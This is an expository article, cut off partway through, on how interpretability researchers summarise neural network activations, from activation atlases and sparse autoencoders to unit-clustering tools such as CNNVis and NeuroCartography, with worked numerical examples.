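# Summaries of neural network activations that link groups to individual units and example inputs

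## What is summarised: inputs, units and activations

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a class label or a prediction of the next word. It does this through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those in the layer before. Training adjusts this computation automatically to produce the right outputs, so no engineer decides what the intermediate numbers represent. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks work inside, try to find out by running many inputs through the network, recording the intermediate numbers and looking for patterns.

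The record soon grows too large to read, so researchers summarise it. In a summary, an item on the screen (such as a tile on a map, a node in a graph or a branch of a tree) stands for a group, which is a set of recorded quantities or of the components that produced them. In drill-down, a user opens a group to see its members, then opens a member to see the inputs behind it. A summary has traceability if a user can follow every item in it back to the recorded numbers and inputs it came from.

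### One network and its units

Much of the work on images concerns a single network, InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. In *Going deeper with convolutions*, Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) describe how they built it for that year's ImageNet challenge, a contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 classes. Some of the classes are very similar, such as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog. The training set had about 1.2 million labelled images. A combination of seven such networks won the classification contest, with the correct class missing from its five best guesses for 6.67% of the images. The network is small by present standards, with fewer than seven million parameters.

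Its nine main layers run from 3a to 5b (interpretability papers write mixed3a to mixed5b). Each layer applies many small pattern detectors in parallel and passes on all their outputs together. The first layer has 256 outputs and the last has 1,024, with a total of 5,488 across all nine.

A unit is one component of a layer whose output a researcher can record. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same detectors at every position of a grid over the image. In this network, a unit is one detector applied across the whole grid. Engineers call it a channel, and many papers call it a neuron. A unit's output at one position is an activation, a number that is high when the unit detects the pattern it is tuned to.

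*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) describes a layer's output as a cube of activations, with image position along two axes and the channel along the third. An activation vector is a slice through the cube at one position and contains the outputs of all units for one patch of one image. An activation map is a slice at one channel and contains one unit's outputs at every position, so it shows where in the image that unit fired. In mixed4c, a layer in the middle of the network, the grid measures 14 by 14 and there are 512 units. One photograph therefore yields 196 activation vectors of 512 numbers each, and the same numbers can be divided into 512 activation maps of 196 numbers each.

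Across the nine layers, a single image produces about 1.2 million activations. The full training set would produce roughly 1.5 trillion.

The layers also differ in what their activations capture. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) report that early layers of InceptionV1 respond to textures and simple patterns, and middle layers to things like eyes, leaves and water that many classes share. The final layers respond to features much closer to the classes themselves. A summary of one layer therefore describes one stage of the computation, and the same photographs can fall into quite different groups a few layers later.

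### Giving the numbers a meaning

An activation of 4.2 has no unit of measurement and means nothing by itself. The simplest way to interpret it is with a dataset example, which is a real input, or part of one, that illustrates what a unit or group responds to. *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2016) presents CNNVis, a tool that runs a large set of image patches through the network and keeps the five with the highest activation for each unit. By default it displays only the top one.

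Feature visualisation synthesises inputs instead of searching for them. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, start from random noise and adjust the image step by step until it strongly activates a chosen unit. The same procedure can also aim for an image whose activations point in the same direction as a chosen activation vector. The resulting pictures are often vivid, but unlike dataset examples, they are made afterwards and are not part of the record. A synthetic image can therefore illustrate a group without showing which inputs the group contains.

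Neither kind of picture shows whether the network used an activation. Researchers study this with attribution, an estimate of how much one internal quantity contributed to a later one, such as the score for a class. Carter and colleagues compute it as h · ∇logit, where h is an activation vector and the logit is the raw class score before the network converts scores into probabilities. They multiply each activation by the rate at which the score rises as that activation rises, then add up the results. A unit with an activation of 4 and a rate of 0.5 contributes 2 to the score. The method works well in mixed5b because the class scores depend linearly on that layer. In earlier layers it is an approximation, and the result for one patch varies with the rest of the image. Carter and colleagues describe the class labels it gives those layers as "somewhat chaotic".

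An activation vector of 512 numbers is a point in 512 dimensions, so showing many of them on a screen requires a projection, which is a two-dimensional layout of the points. The usual methods, t-SNE and UMAP, are designed to keep points that are close in the original space close in the layout, but they only partly succeed. Changing the settings or the method can give a different picture of the same data. Carter and colleagues also caution that a smooth path across the layout, such as one from water to beach to rocky cliff, may not be smooth in the original space. Neighbouring points in the layout are probably alike, but the layout's overall shape is less reliable.

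A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated things, so no single label fits it. In *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017) found a closely related problem in networks that read text one word at a time and carry forward a memory vector of several hundred units. Almost every word changed almost every unit, and a single unit could respond strongly to a whole set of words.

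Sparse autoencoders are the main current answer to this in work on language models. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions drawn from a long list. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptViz*, give the standard form:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the activation vector, z lists the strength of each direction, f typically sets negative values to zero, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b to keep x̂ close to x and most entries of z at zero, either by penalising the entries' total size or by capping how many can be nonzero. Each direction is an SAE feature. Li and colleagues use autoencoders that turn vectors of 2,304 numbers from Gemma-2-2b, a small open language model, into 16,384 possible features. Researchers hope that each feature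 represents one thing where a unit represented several. However, training does not label the features, and because x̂ only approximates x, a summary built from features describes the original activations only indirectly.

### The activation record as a table

Picturing the activation record as a table, with a row for each input and a column for each unit or SAE feature, makes all of these summaries easier to compare. Each cell holds one number, but for an image a unit produces a whole activation map. A researcher can reduce the map to its maximum or mean, or use a separate row for each patch.

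Grouping similar rows sorts the inputs into kinds, based on how the network represents them. Activation atlases do this by laying out a million activation vectors on a map and averaging those that fall close together. Grouping similar columns sorts the units into kinds. A researcher can also group the rows by a human-supplied label, such as the class of each photograph, and average within each label to get a class summary with one row per class.

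These operations can be combined. To group units, Liu and colleagues first average each unit's activations over all training images of a class, then cluster the units on those averages. They average first for speed. With a standard set of 50,000 training images in ten classes, this reduces the data for each unit from 50,000 numbers to ten. They state that this step assumes units with similar activations have similar roles. Ming and colleagues cluster the units and words in their table at the same time, so that each cluster of units comes with a cluster of the words that affect it most.

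Suppose we record the activations of a three-unit layer on four images, two of wheels and two of fur.

| Image | Shows | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | wheel | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| B | wheel | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| C | fur | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| D | fur | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Average, wheels | | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Average, fur | | 0 | 2 | 4.5 |

Grouping the rows by distance puts A with B and C with D, which matches the labels. The columns can be grouped by using each unit's two class averages as its coordinates, which gives (4.5, 0) for unit 1, (4.5, 2) for unit 2 and (0, 4.5) for unit 3. The distance from unit 2 is 2 to unit 1 and about 5.1 to unit 3. Any ordinary clustering method that has to form two groups will put units 1 and 2 together, and a person or program naming the group will call it "wheel".

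The calculation is correct, but the name leaves out unit 2's response to image D. Sorting the images by their activation of unit 2 puts B first at 5, followed by A and D at 4. Image D shows fur, yet it activates this supposed wheel unit as strongly as A, one of the two wheel images. The class average hid this because activations of 0 for C and 4 for D average to 2, the same as if the unit had responded weakly to both fur images. Showing only the strongest example, B, would also have hidden it. The unit's activation map for D could help explain the response. High values over a cartwheel behind the animal would mean that the label "fur" described the image incompletely, while high values over the fur itself would suggest that the unit is polysemantic.

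Li and colleagues report a similar case in Gemma-2-2b, where an automatic description of one feature read "references to plants and plant-related topics". Most of the evidence supported this description. Their tool plots how strongly each text sample activates a feature against how well the sample fits the description, and one sample activated this feature strongly but fit poorly. It used the word "plant" to mean a factory. The feature responded to the word as well as to the botanical idea, which a user could learn only by reading the sample itself.

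A table of activations records which things occur together, but not how one unit influences another. Some summaries are therefore graphs whose links include an estimate of that influence. A class-level attribution graph, introduced by the Summit system, shows the units and connections that recur across all images of one class. A prompt-level attribution graph shows the features and connections that led a language model to its output on one prompt. These prompt-level graphs can have a great many nodes, so researchers often merge several features into a single node, called a supernode.

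### Overview first, details on demand

The practice of starting from groups and opening them one at a time predates its use in studying neural networks. In *The Eyes Have It* (1996), Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, stated it as a rule for designing visual interfaces to large collections of data: "overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand". The overview covers the entire collection. Zooming brings up the items of interest, and filtering removes the rest. Once a few dozen items remain, the user should be able to select any of them and see its details, usually with a click.

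He supported the rule with practical experience. He printed it ten times, one line for each project in which he had rediscovered it, and called it only a starting point. His fuller list of tasks adds viewing relationships among items, keeping a history of the user's actions, and extracting a subset for use elsewhere.

The rule understandably appealed to people who build tools for activations. Carter and colleagues observe that looking through millions of examples one by one is impractical, and that people are bad at comparing large numbers of unorganised examples. The six deep learning experts who helped to design CNNVis said they needed an overview before starting any analysis, since a layer may hold thousands of units. Ming and colleagues adopt the rule by name, to avoid overloading their users. In their tool, a user selects a cluster of units to see the words associated with it, then selects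 one unit to see the distribution of its responses to different words.

Activations differ from the collections that Shneiderman had in mind, whose items came with attributes that anyone could read, such as a film's director or a city's name. A unit has no such attributes, so the overview has to rely on computed groups and on labels that a person or program has guessed. The user sees something directly recognisable only at the last step, in the images or the text. Details on demand therefore add to the overview and also let the user check it. In a cluster made up mostly of units that detect stripes, for example, one of the CNNVis experts found a unit that detects patches of colour and dragged it into another cluster.

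## Maps of averaged activations: activation atlases and their alternatives

Feature visualisation can turn each of the 196 activation vectors that one photograph produces in layer mixed4c into a small synthetic picture. The resulting grid shows how the layer responds to that photograph, but gives little idea of how it responds to a whole dataset. In 2014, Andrej Karpathy arranged photographs so that those with similar activations lay near one another. Viewers could take in a dataset at a glance, but had to guess what neighbouring photographs had in common.

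An activation atlas arranges activation vectors from many images on a map, then covers the map with synthetic pictures instead of photographs. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* justifies mapping vectors instead of single units by comparing units to letters and vectors to words. The 26 letters are enough to write any English word, but a list of common words gives a better idea of what people write about. Similarly, the vectors that occur in practice show which combinations of units the network uses.

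### From a million images to a grid of cells

Carter and colleagues run one million random images from ImageNet's training set through InceptionV1. From each image they keep one activation vector, taken at a random position away from the edges, where the image border distorts the values. For the layer mixed4c, that is about half a percent of the vectors the images produce.

UMAP lays the vectors out in two dimensions. A million dots would be unreadable, so Carter and colleagues divide the layout into a grid and average the vectors in each cell. They then synthesise an icon for each average, and can scale it to the number of vectors in the cell. The online explorer from Distill, the journal that published the work, offers grids from 20 by 20 to 320 by 320. If a million vectors were spread evenly, each cell would hold 2,500 vectors in the coarsest grid and about ten in the finest.

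A code notebook, *Simple Activation Atlas*, reproduces the method on 100,000 vectors from mixed4c and shows several choices that affect the map. UMAP compares the vectors by angle and ignores their length, so weak and strong versions of the same pattern are placed together. The averaging step does take length into account, so the strong version has more influence on the cell's average. Before drawing the grid, the code moves the most extreme points in to the map's border, where they join the cells there. It draws an icon only for cells with more than ten vectors, so a rare kind of activation can leave a blank. It also leaves UMAP's random seed unset, so a second run on the same data may produce a different map.

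### How a cell gets its icon and its label

To make an icon, the optimiser adjusts a synthetic image until its activations resemble the cell's average. Let v be the average vector and h the activation vector that the synthetic image produces at one position. The usual method maximises the dot product h · v, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. An image can score well on this measure by exciting a few of the right units enormously while neglecting the rest. Carter and colleagues therefore maximise

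(h · v)^(n+1) / (|h| |v|)^n

where |h| and |v| are the lengths of the vectors. This is the dot product multiplied n times by the cosine of the angle between h and v, which is 1 when they point the same way and falls towards 0 as they approach a right angle.

Suppose a layer has two units and v = (3, 4). One candidate image produces h = (3, 4), which matches v exactly, and another produces h = (10, 0), which activates only the first unit. Their dot products with v are 25 and 30, so the dot product alone ranks the wrong image higher. Their cosines with v are 1 and 0.6. Multiplying each dot product by its cosine raised to the power n gives scores of 25 and 18 for n = 1, and 25 and about 3.9 for n = 4, the exponent in the notebook.

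An icon shows which combination of units fired, but not how strongly. The formula equals |h| |v| multiplied by the cosine to the power n + 1, and |v| stays constant during optimisation. Two cells whose averages point in the same direction therefore give the optimiser the same task, even if one average is ten times as long. Averaging vectors that point in different directions produces a short average, and the icon doesn't show this.

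Carter and colleagues also got better icons by first "whitening" the activations, which means rescaling them to even out directions in which all the activations tend to be large. They write that they do not fully understand why this helps.

Carter and colleagues use attribution to label each cell. For each of the million vectors, they calculate h · ∇logit for every class, where h is now the recorded vector. They average the results over the cell and label it with the class that has the highest average. Max pooling, a step in the network, passes on only the largest value in a small neighbourhood, which makes the gradient, ∇logit, noisy. Carter and colleagues therefore replace max pooling with a smooth approximation when they calculate the gradient.

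Averaging attribution removes the effect of context. A patch of water may support one class in a harbour scene and another in a photograph of a reef, but the label shows only which class gains most on average across all the scenes. In the early layers this average is close to zero for every class, which makes the labels there erratic. Even in later layers, the icon and label describe different things, because the icon depends on what the layer has computed so far, while the label also depends on what all the following layers do with it.

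### Reading the map of one layer

The atlas of mixed4c shows how an icon and its labels can differ. Its upper left shows mammal eyes, noses and fur, with little distinction between species. The area below shows the backs of four-legged animals, then legs and feet on various kinds of ground, then bare ground, which gradually gives way to sand and water. The water icons contain no animals, yet many of their labels are animals, such as "starfish", "stingray", "sea lion" and "hippopotamus". The network has evidently learned to use the sea as evidence for the animals that live in it. Lakes and oceans occupy the same area, so the network hardly separates fresh water from salt water at this layer.

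ImageNet has very few classes for people, but people occupy a large region of the map. The labels in this region are for things that people use, wear or do, such as "flute", "bow tie" and "basketball". The variety in how the network represents people is not apparent from a list of its classes. The icons in this region also have nearly uniform skin colour, which Carter and colleagues suspect reflects the training photographs.

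The cells that contribute to "cabbage" illustrate the progression from textures to classes. In mixed3b they are vague textures, in mixed4c they resemble leaves of no particular plant, and by mixed5b the leaves curl into a ball. Separate patterns can also merge in later layers. Sand and water are separate regions of the mixed4c atlas, both with strong attribution to "sandbar", but mixed5b has icons that contain both.

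A user can also dim the cells with low attribution to a chosen class. For "fireboat", the cells that stay bright in mixed4d form separate regions of windows, cranes and water. The windows support "streetcar" even more strongly than "fireboat", and the surroundings, buildings or water, distinguish the two. Carter and colleagues say they picked these examples for brevity, so the examples don't show how often a class divides into such distinct regions.

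### Atlases of a single class

Dimming leaves the relevant cells scattered over a large map. A class atlas keeps only the vectors that matter to one class and makes a new layout from them. Carter and colleagues use t-SNE for this layout, which gave better results than UMAP, possibly because the data are sparser.

They have two ways of deciding which vectors matter. Filtering by rank keeps a vector only if the chosen class is the one it supports most. Filtering by magnitude keeps a vector if its attribution to the chosen class is large, even if it supports another class more. Suppose three patches had the following attributions:

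| Patch | Attribution to "snorkel" | Highest attribution to another class |
|---|---|---|
| Diving mask | 5 | 1 |
| Reef fish | 3 | 6 |
| Plain blue water | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Filtering by rank would keep the mask and the water but drop the fish, while filtering by magnitude, with a threshold of 2, would keep the mask and the fish but drop the water. Rank is therefore better for showing weak background evidence, and magnitude is better for showing objects that often accompany the class but have classes of their own. A user who sees only one of the maps could easily conclude that the missing fish or water doesn't contribute to the class.

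The filters for a class atlas select activation vectors by attribution, so errors in attribution affect which vectors the atlas shows. In layers before mixed5b, the attribution is an approximation, and readers cannot see which vectors were excluded because of it.

Google's announcement of the work, also titled *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, gives further examples. The atlas for "red fox" contains pointed ears, white snouts surrounded by red fur, and woods or snow. The one for "ibex" contains horns, brown fur, and rocky hillsides. The one for "artichoke" contains the vegetable's texture at many sizes and purple flowers, presumably the plant's blossoms.

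### Testing a map with patches

If the atlas correctly shows which features support a class, adding one of them to a photograph should raise the class's score. Carter and colleagues look for features to test by comparing two related classes. They filter the activations by magnitude and plot each one horizontally by the difference between its attributions to the two classes, using t-SNE to place similar icons near one another vertically. Icons at the far left or right represent activations that support one class much more than the other.

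In the comparison of "snorkel" with "scuba diver", the scuba side includes an icon of something round, shiny and metallic that is attributed most strongly to "steam locomotive". Carter and colleagues infer that the network recognises air tanks with the same detectors it uses for locomotives. They tested this by pasting something that looked like the icon into a photograph of a snorkeller.

Their best-known case compares "grey whale" with "great white shark". The shark side shows the expected water and fins, but also an icon that looks like a baseball. The activations behind that icon support several ball classes, most strongly "baseball". They propose that one detector responds both to a baseball's red stitching and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. When they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network's top class became "great white shark". A larger baseball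 dominated the picture, and the top class became "baseball".

The third pair was "frying pan" and "wok". Noodles appeared on the wok side, but closer to the middle of the plot than the icons in the other comparisons. Adding a patch of noodles also lowered the score for "frying pan" by less, as expected from the smaller difference in attribution. Carter and colleagues suspect that the model associates noodles with woks because the training set has more pictures of noodles in woks than in frying pans.

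Because three photographs are weak evidence, the researchers then tested ten patches, each on 1,000 training images of the relevant class. The patches changed the network's answer to the intended class in about 2 in 5 images. The rate rose to about 1 in 2 when they used each patch's most effective size and chose the best of the four corners for each image. The lower figure better describes what a patch does without such tuning.

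A patch can also change the network's answer by covering part of the original object. To control for this, Carter and colleagues compared each patch with one of random noise, which hides evidence without adding any. In addition, a patch succeeded only if the network chose one particular class out of 1,000, and covering part of a whale is a poor explanation for a consistent change to "great white shark".

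The experimenters report that many class comparisons yield no such patch, that many icons have little or no effect when pasted in, and that they tried only one network. Adversarial patches, which an optimiser designs to fool a network, work far more reliably, and other methods would be better for finding weaknesses systematically. The test is interesting because people thought of the patches by looking at the atlas. It supports the attributions at the extremes of a comparison plot, where the experimenters chose their candidates, but provides much weaker evidence about an ordinary cell in the middle of a map. The test also changes only the input, so a successful baseball patch is consistent with a shared detector for stitching and teeth but does not isolate one.

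### What the map leaves out

An atlas can show only activations that occur in its sample. Carter and colleagues sampled the training set because they wanted to know what the network had learned to recognise. Someone interested in the network's behaviour on medical scans would have to sample those scans. The amount of data seems to matter less than its source, as the team often found 100,000 activation vectors sufficient.

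The choice of grid has a similar effect to the choice of bin width in a histogram. If the cells are too large, averaging can hide an important pattern. The explorer can make the grid finer as the user zooms in, which reduces this problem but doesn't correct the distortions of the projection.

The most serious loss is information about how activations combine. A few hundred units can produce an enormous number of combinations, so an atlas shows only a sample of them. It does not show which parts two cells share. A striped cat and a striped cushion might activate the same stripe detector and still lie far apart on the map, with nothing to connect them. A reader also cannot work out from the map how the network would respond to a combination missing from the sample.

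Maps of different layers have different layouts, so a region of fur in the upper left of one may appear anywhere in the next. The same is true of maps of different networks. Carter and colleagues concede that a person comparing atlases of two slightly different models would learn almost nothing, which makes atlases a poor guide for engineers who want to improve a model. Each atlas also takes several minutes to several hours to compute.

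Some of these problems come from grouping the vectors after projection instead of before it. K-means, for instance, can divide the original vectors into a fixed number of clusters, each around a centre that is close to real activations. The average of a grid cell may not be close to any, because the cell's members may be neighbours only in the projection. Carter and colleagues tried k-means, a version of it that compares angles, and DBSCAN, which looks for dense regions, but subjectively judged the resulting icons worse and harder to interpret. They also wanted a map that people could zoom, and a grid can be divided into smaller cells that stay in place. These are reasonable grounds for designing an interface, but they don't show that grid cells are better groups. Carter and colleagues describe the choice between the methods as an open question.

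### Whether a cell can be opened

The article presents an atlas as a hierarchical overview in which readers can drill down from a large cell to smaller cells, but not to photographs. The explorer has controls for grid size, icon density, class filter and location, and it displays the number of activations in an average. None of its labelled controls opens a cell to show the source images or the strongest units.

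The notebook, *Simple Activation Atlas*, comes closer than the interface to linking each cell to units and example inputs. It finds the row numbers of all the vectors in a cell but uses them only to calculate the average. Listing the strongest units would take very little extra code, since the average vector has one entry per unit and the program would only need to sort the entries.

Recovering the images is harder. The notebook loads a table with a column for each of the 512 units but none for the image or the position of the patch, so the source of each row is unknown. An atlas can be traced back to its images only if the person who collects the vectors also saves an image identifier and a position with each one. These add very little data to the 512 activations but are hard to reconstruct later.

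Without this link, a reader who doubts an icon cannot check it directly. The baseball icon might have come from a cell full of sharks' mouths, baseballs, or a mixture. Carter and colleagues tested its effect on the output, which does not show what the cell contained.

### Overlapping clusters: TopoAct

In *TopoAct*, Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues (2019) object that averaging activation vectors on a flat layout carries the projection's errors into the groups. Their tool groups the vectors in the original high-dimensional space, then draws the result. It uses the mapper construction, a technique from topological data analysis, which studies the shape of point clouds.

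They take 300 images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and, as in an atlas, keep one random activation vector per image. They divide the range of vector lengths into 70 overlapping intervals. Within each interval, DBSCAN groups nearby vectors into clusters and sets isolated ones aside. Each cluster becomes a node in a graph. Because the intervals overlap, a vector can belong to two clusters, and the tool links clusters that share vectors. The thickness of a link reflects the number of shared vectors divided by the number of distinct vectors in the two clusters. For example, clusters of 100 and 80 vectors with 30 in common would score 30/150, or 0.2.

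TopoAct sorts activation vectors by length before it looks for clusters, whereas the activation atlas notebook lays them out by angle alone. TopoAct may therefore put strong and weak versions of one pattern in separate nodes, perhaps with a chain of intermediate nodes between them.

Rathore and colleagues are mainly interested in places where such a chain divides. In mixed4c they found a node of 381 vectors whose three main classes were "rugby ball", "Indian elephant" and "wig". These class names are useless as a label, but the photographs explain the grouping. Those of rugby players and elephants include both legs and faces, and those of wigs include faces. One branch from the node leads to the legs of dogs and horses. The other leads to classes that have no obvious connection but whose photographs all contain people, mostly in close-up.

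The same vectors are scattered across the UMAP and t-SNE layouts, where they are not recognizable as a group. To check whether the branches were real, Rathore and colleagues took about 86,000 vectors from the surrounding region and projected them with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation. The vectors from the branches separated from their neighbours. This is good evidence that UMAP and t-SNE had hidden a structure present in the sample, but it does not establish that another 300,000 vectors would produce the same branches.

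Clicking on a node in TopoAct shows its three most common classes, the percentage of members in each, and up to five input photographs per class. The tool also shows a synthetic picture for each example's activation vector and another for the node's average, so a user can compare the average with individual members. However, fifteen examples are a small sample of a large node, and they come only from the main classes, so the unusual members, which might contradict the summary, are the most likely to be missing.

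The tool also works on text. Rathore and colleagues recorded an activation vector from BERT, an early language model, for each of 81,857 words and punctuation marks. In the last layer, one chain of nodes split into a branch for "me" and a branch for "my". The "my" branch included a sentence about "riding on me bike", where a dialect speaker says "me" for "my". The full sentence shows that the model had placed the word by its role, but a reader who saw only the word would think the grouping was wrong.

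The method's weakness is that the user must choose several settings, including the intervals, their overlap and the distance at which vectors count as close, and there is no accepted way to choose them. Rathore and colleagues warn that people may adjust the settings until they see what they want to see. Their own examples use different settings for the last layer of the same network, which was trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They found a division between horses and deer with 40 intervals and 20% overlap, and one between frogs and cats with 100 intervals and 40% overlap. They also report that some nodes contain thousands of vectors, too many for three classes to represent, and that their published examples come from smaller nodes.

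### Groups of real images: Neural Activation Patterns

In *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022) summarize a layer with groups of photographs. Each group, called a neural activation pattern, contains whole images that produce similar activations across all the layer's units.

They first reduce each activation map to one or two numbers, by default the mean, so that an animal at the top of a picture counts the same as one at the bottom. They then divide each unit's values by its largest absolute value across the sampled images. Otherwise a unit with activations up to 10 would influence the grouping far more than one that never exceeds 1, although later layers may rely on both equally. Finally, they find the groups with HDBSCAN, a relative of DBSCAN that needs less tuning and doesn't require the number of groups in advance. For the large networks, they used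 1% of ImageNet's training set, or about 12,000 images.

The groups depend on how each unit's activation map is summarized. In an early layer of Inception V3, a successor to InceptionV1, using each unit's maximum put pictures with artificial white backgrounds in the same group as pictures that had bright areas. Using the mean split the white-background pictures into three groups, and using the mean and standard deviation together put most of them in one. The maximum shows only that a unit responded strongly somewhere in the picture, while the mean and standard deviation also depend on how much of the picture it responded to.

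The accompanying viewer has the links that the atlas explorer lacks. For each group, it shows all the member images, with the most typical first, and statistics for every unit, including the average and quartiles of its activation within the group. The user can also select an image and see which groups contain it in each layer. In ResNet50, another image classifier, a photograph of a moving van belongs first to a group of objects in nature, then to a group of vehicles, and finally to a group of moving vans. The layers don't need to be aligned because the user follows an image between them instead of a position on a map. Some images belong to no group in the early layers, so the user can follow them only from a later layer.

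Real images also expose problems in the data. In a late layer of a related network, Bäuerle and colleagues found a group of images showing people holding fish. They checked the training images for "tench", a freshwater fish, and found that almost all showed a person with a catch. The network may have learned features of the angler as well as the fish. An atlas icon that combines fingers and scales could suggest something similar, but the user would have to find the photographs another way.

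To test whether people interpret the groups alike, Bäuerle and colleagues sent some of them, without labels, to eight machine learning practitioners and asked for short titles. Agreement was high. Most called one series "winged animals" or something close to it, then "butterflies", then "yellow butterfly". The study was small and informal, and it measured only agreement about the pictures. People could agree on "yellow butterfly" even if the layer were responding to the blurred green background that the pictures also share. Bäuerle and colleagues acknowledge that a name people agree on may not reflect what the model represents, and they propose adding attribution. Without it, their method shows which images a layer treats as similar, but not why, or whether the similarity affects the output.

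The groups also depend on the sample. More images generally produce more and finer groups, and in a small network the training set yielded a group of night scenes that the test set did not. Early layers give fewer groups, and these are harder to interpret. Two photographs rarely have the same mixture of edges and colours, even if both contain fur and sky, so a method that compares whole images finds few similarities to group them by. An atlas compares patches and can still find textures in these layers.

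### Photographs in place of icons

A map can keep the layout of an activation atlas but show real images instead of synthetic ones. histox's *Layer Activations*, a documentation page for software that analyses images of tissue, describes "mosaic maps", which are made by projecting a layer's activations with UMAP and laying the corresponding images over a grid. A pathologist can recognise the tissue in these images, which is not true of most synthetic icons. But each image shows one member of a grid cell, not the average of all its members, so it may not be typical.

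Developers have also begun to map SAE features of newer vision models. The undated code for one *explorer app* uses DINOv3, a vision model from Meta, by default. It stores UMAP coordinates and the index numbers of the images that most activate each feature. A program can use these index numbers, which the atlas notebook lacks, to retrieve the images.

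## Groups of units that respond alike

An activation atlas shows the combinations of units that a network uses, but its icons do not identify the units in each combination. To find out which units detect dogs' faces, or how many do, a reader has to group the units. Several units in one layer often respond to nearly the same pattern, which a reader can easily miss when inspecting them one at a time.

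The groups depend on what counts as responding alike. A unit that detects wheels and one that detects windscreens respond strongly to the same classes, since cars and trucks have both, and probably to many of the same photographs. But they respond to different parts of the image, so a method that compares where units respond would separate them.

### CNNVis: units that favour the same classes

CNNVis, the tool by Liu and colleagues, describes each unit by its average activation on each class, as in the earlier example with wheels and fur. It then clusters the units of a layer with k-means or MeanShift. MeanShift treats each unit's averages as the coordinates of a point and moves each point towards the mean of its neighbours until the points gather in the densest regions. It suits users who don't know how many groups to expect.

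To keep a deep network readable, CNNVis also divides the layers into blocks at each pooling step and shows one layer from each block until the user expands it. It represents each group by several units near the group's centre, drawn as image patches. More important units get larger patches, and the user can choose to measure importance by average activation, maximum activation or contribution to the final result. Units far from the centre, which are the most likely to be in the wrong group, are therefore the least likely to be chosen as representatives.

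A second view makes up for some of this. It shows a group as a coloured matrix with a row for each unit and a column for each class, and reorders the rows to put similar units next to each other. The cells show the same averages that the clustering used, so a user can see why two units ended up together. The matrix doesn't link each cell to the images behind it.

Users can also override the clustering. Liu and colleagues allow this because the algorithm makes mistakes and because users want different things from the groups. One expert moved a colour-patch unit out of a group of stripe units to compare it with other colour-patch units. Stripes and patches of colour occur in photographs of every class, so class averages may not distinguish the units that detect them, but a person can tell these units apart immediately by looking at their image patches. After such a move, the group no longer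 depends only on the recorded activations, so anyone who checks it later needs to know that a person changed it.

### Why CNNVis separates positive and negative connections

Each connection between two units has a weight, and the network multiplies the first unit's output by that weight before passing it to the second. A positive weight raises the second unit's activation and a negative weight lowers it. A large network has millions of connections, so CNNVis merges all the connections between two groups into a single edge.

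CNNVis merges the connections between two groups of units by averaging the positive and negative weights separately. Suppose four connections link a group of stripe units to a group of wheel units, with weights of 0.8, 0.6, −0.7 and −0.7. The two averages are 0.7 and −0.7, which CNNVis draws as a green curve and a red curve. A single average of all four weights would be 0, which would suggest that the groups are unrelated, although every connection is strong.

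This still leaves too many curves. The experts cared most about large weights, so the tool starts with the largest and collects all edges of similar weight. It searches these edges for sets of input groups that all connect to the same output groups, and draws each set as one bundle. It then repeats the search on the remaining edges until their weights fall below a threshold. Weak edges stay hidden unless the user asks for them.

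The signs of the weights helped one expert repair a network that had stopped learning. He had changed its final step and its loss function, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, and the loss had stayed at about 2.0. In CNNVis, he saw that the great majority of edges were negative. The matrix view then showed entire groups of units whose average activation was zero for every class, and the proportion of such units grew towards the higher layers.

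These units replace any negative value with zero. Their inputs were never negative and most of their weights were negative, so they produced mostly zeros. The training method does not update a unit whose output is zero. The expert added batch normalisation, which rescales the values before negative ones become zero. The repaired network had an error rate of 9.43%, compared with about 11.3% for the network he had originally modified.

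Another expert used the groups to compare networks of different sizes. He called a group "impure" if the patches that most activated its units came from different classes. In a network with ten convolutional layers, impure groups became rarer in the higher layers, and the top layer had none. A version with seven convolutional layers had many more impure groups at the top and a slightly higher error rate. In a version with four times as many units, several units in the lower layers had almost identical activations, which suggested that the network was wider than it needed to be.

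Grouping units by their class averages tends to sort them by class, so the purity of the groups in a single network is weak evidence. Comparing networks gives better evidence, because CNNVis grouped the units of each one in the same way. But the case studies report what experts concluded and do not measure the quality of the groups. Three of the six experts co-wrote the paper.

### NeuroCartography: units that fire in the same places

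*NeuroCartography* (Park, Das and colleagues, 2021) groups the units of InceptionV1 without using class labels. It compares the images that activate the units most strongly, then the positions where the units fire. For example, units 460 and 483 in mixed4c both have high values where a dog's face appears, so the system groups them together.

Both comparisons use Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items that two sets share divided by the number of distinct items in the two sets together:

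J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

It ranges from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets.

In the first stage, each unit's set contains the 200 ImageNet training images that produce the highest peak values in its activation map. If two units share 40 of these images, their sets contain 360 distinct images in total, so their similarity is 40/360, or about 0.11. This stage produces preliminary groups within each layer.

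A preliminary group may contain both car units and road units, because cars and roads often appear in the same photographs. The second stage therefore compares activation maps within each preliminary group. It reduces each map to the set of positions where the unit's value is above zero. If two units are each active at 50 positions on an image and share 40 of them, they cover 60 positions in total, so their overlap is 40/60, or about 0.67.

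### Min-hashing and the chance of a collision

Comparing every pair of units takes time proportional to the square of their number. Park and colleagues avoid this with min-hashing, which replaces each set with a few numbers that are likely to match if the sets are similar.

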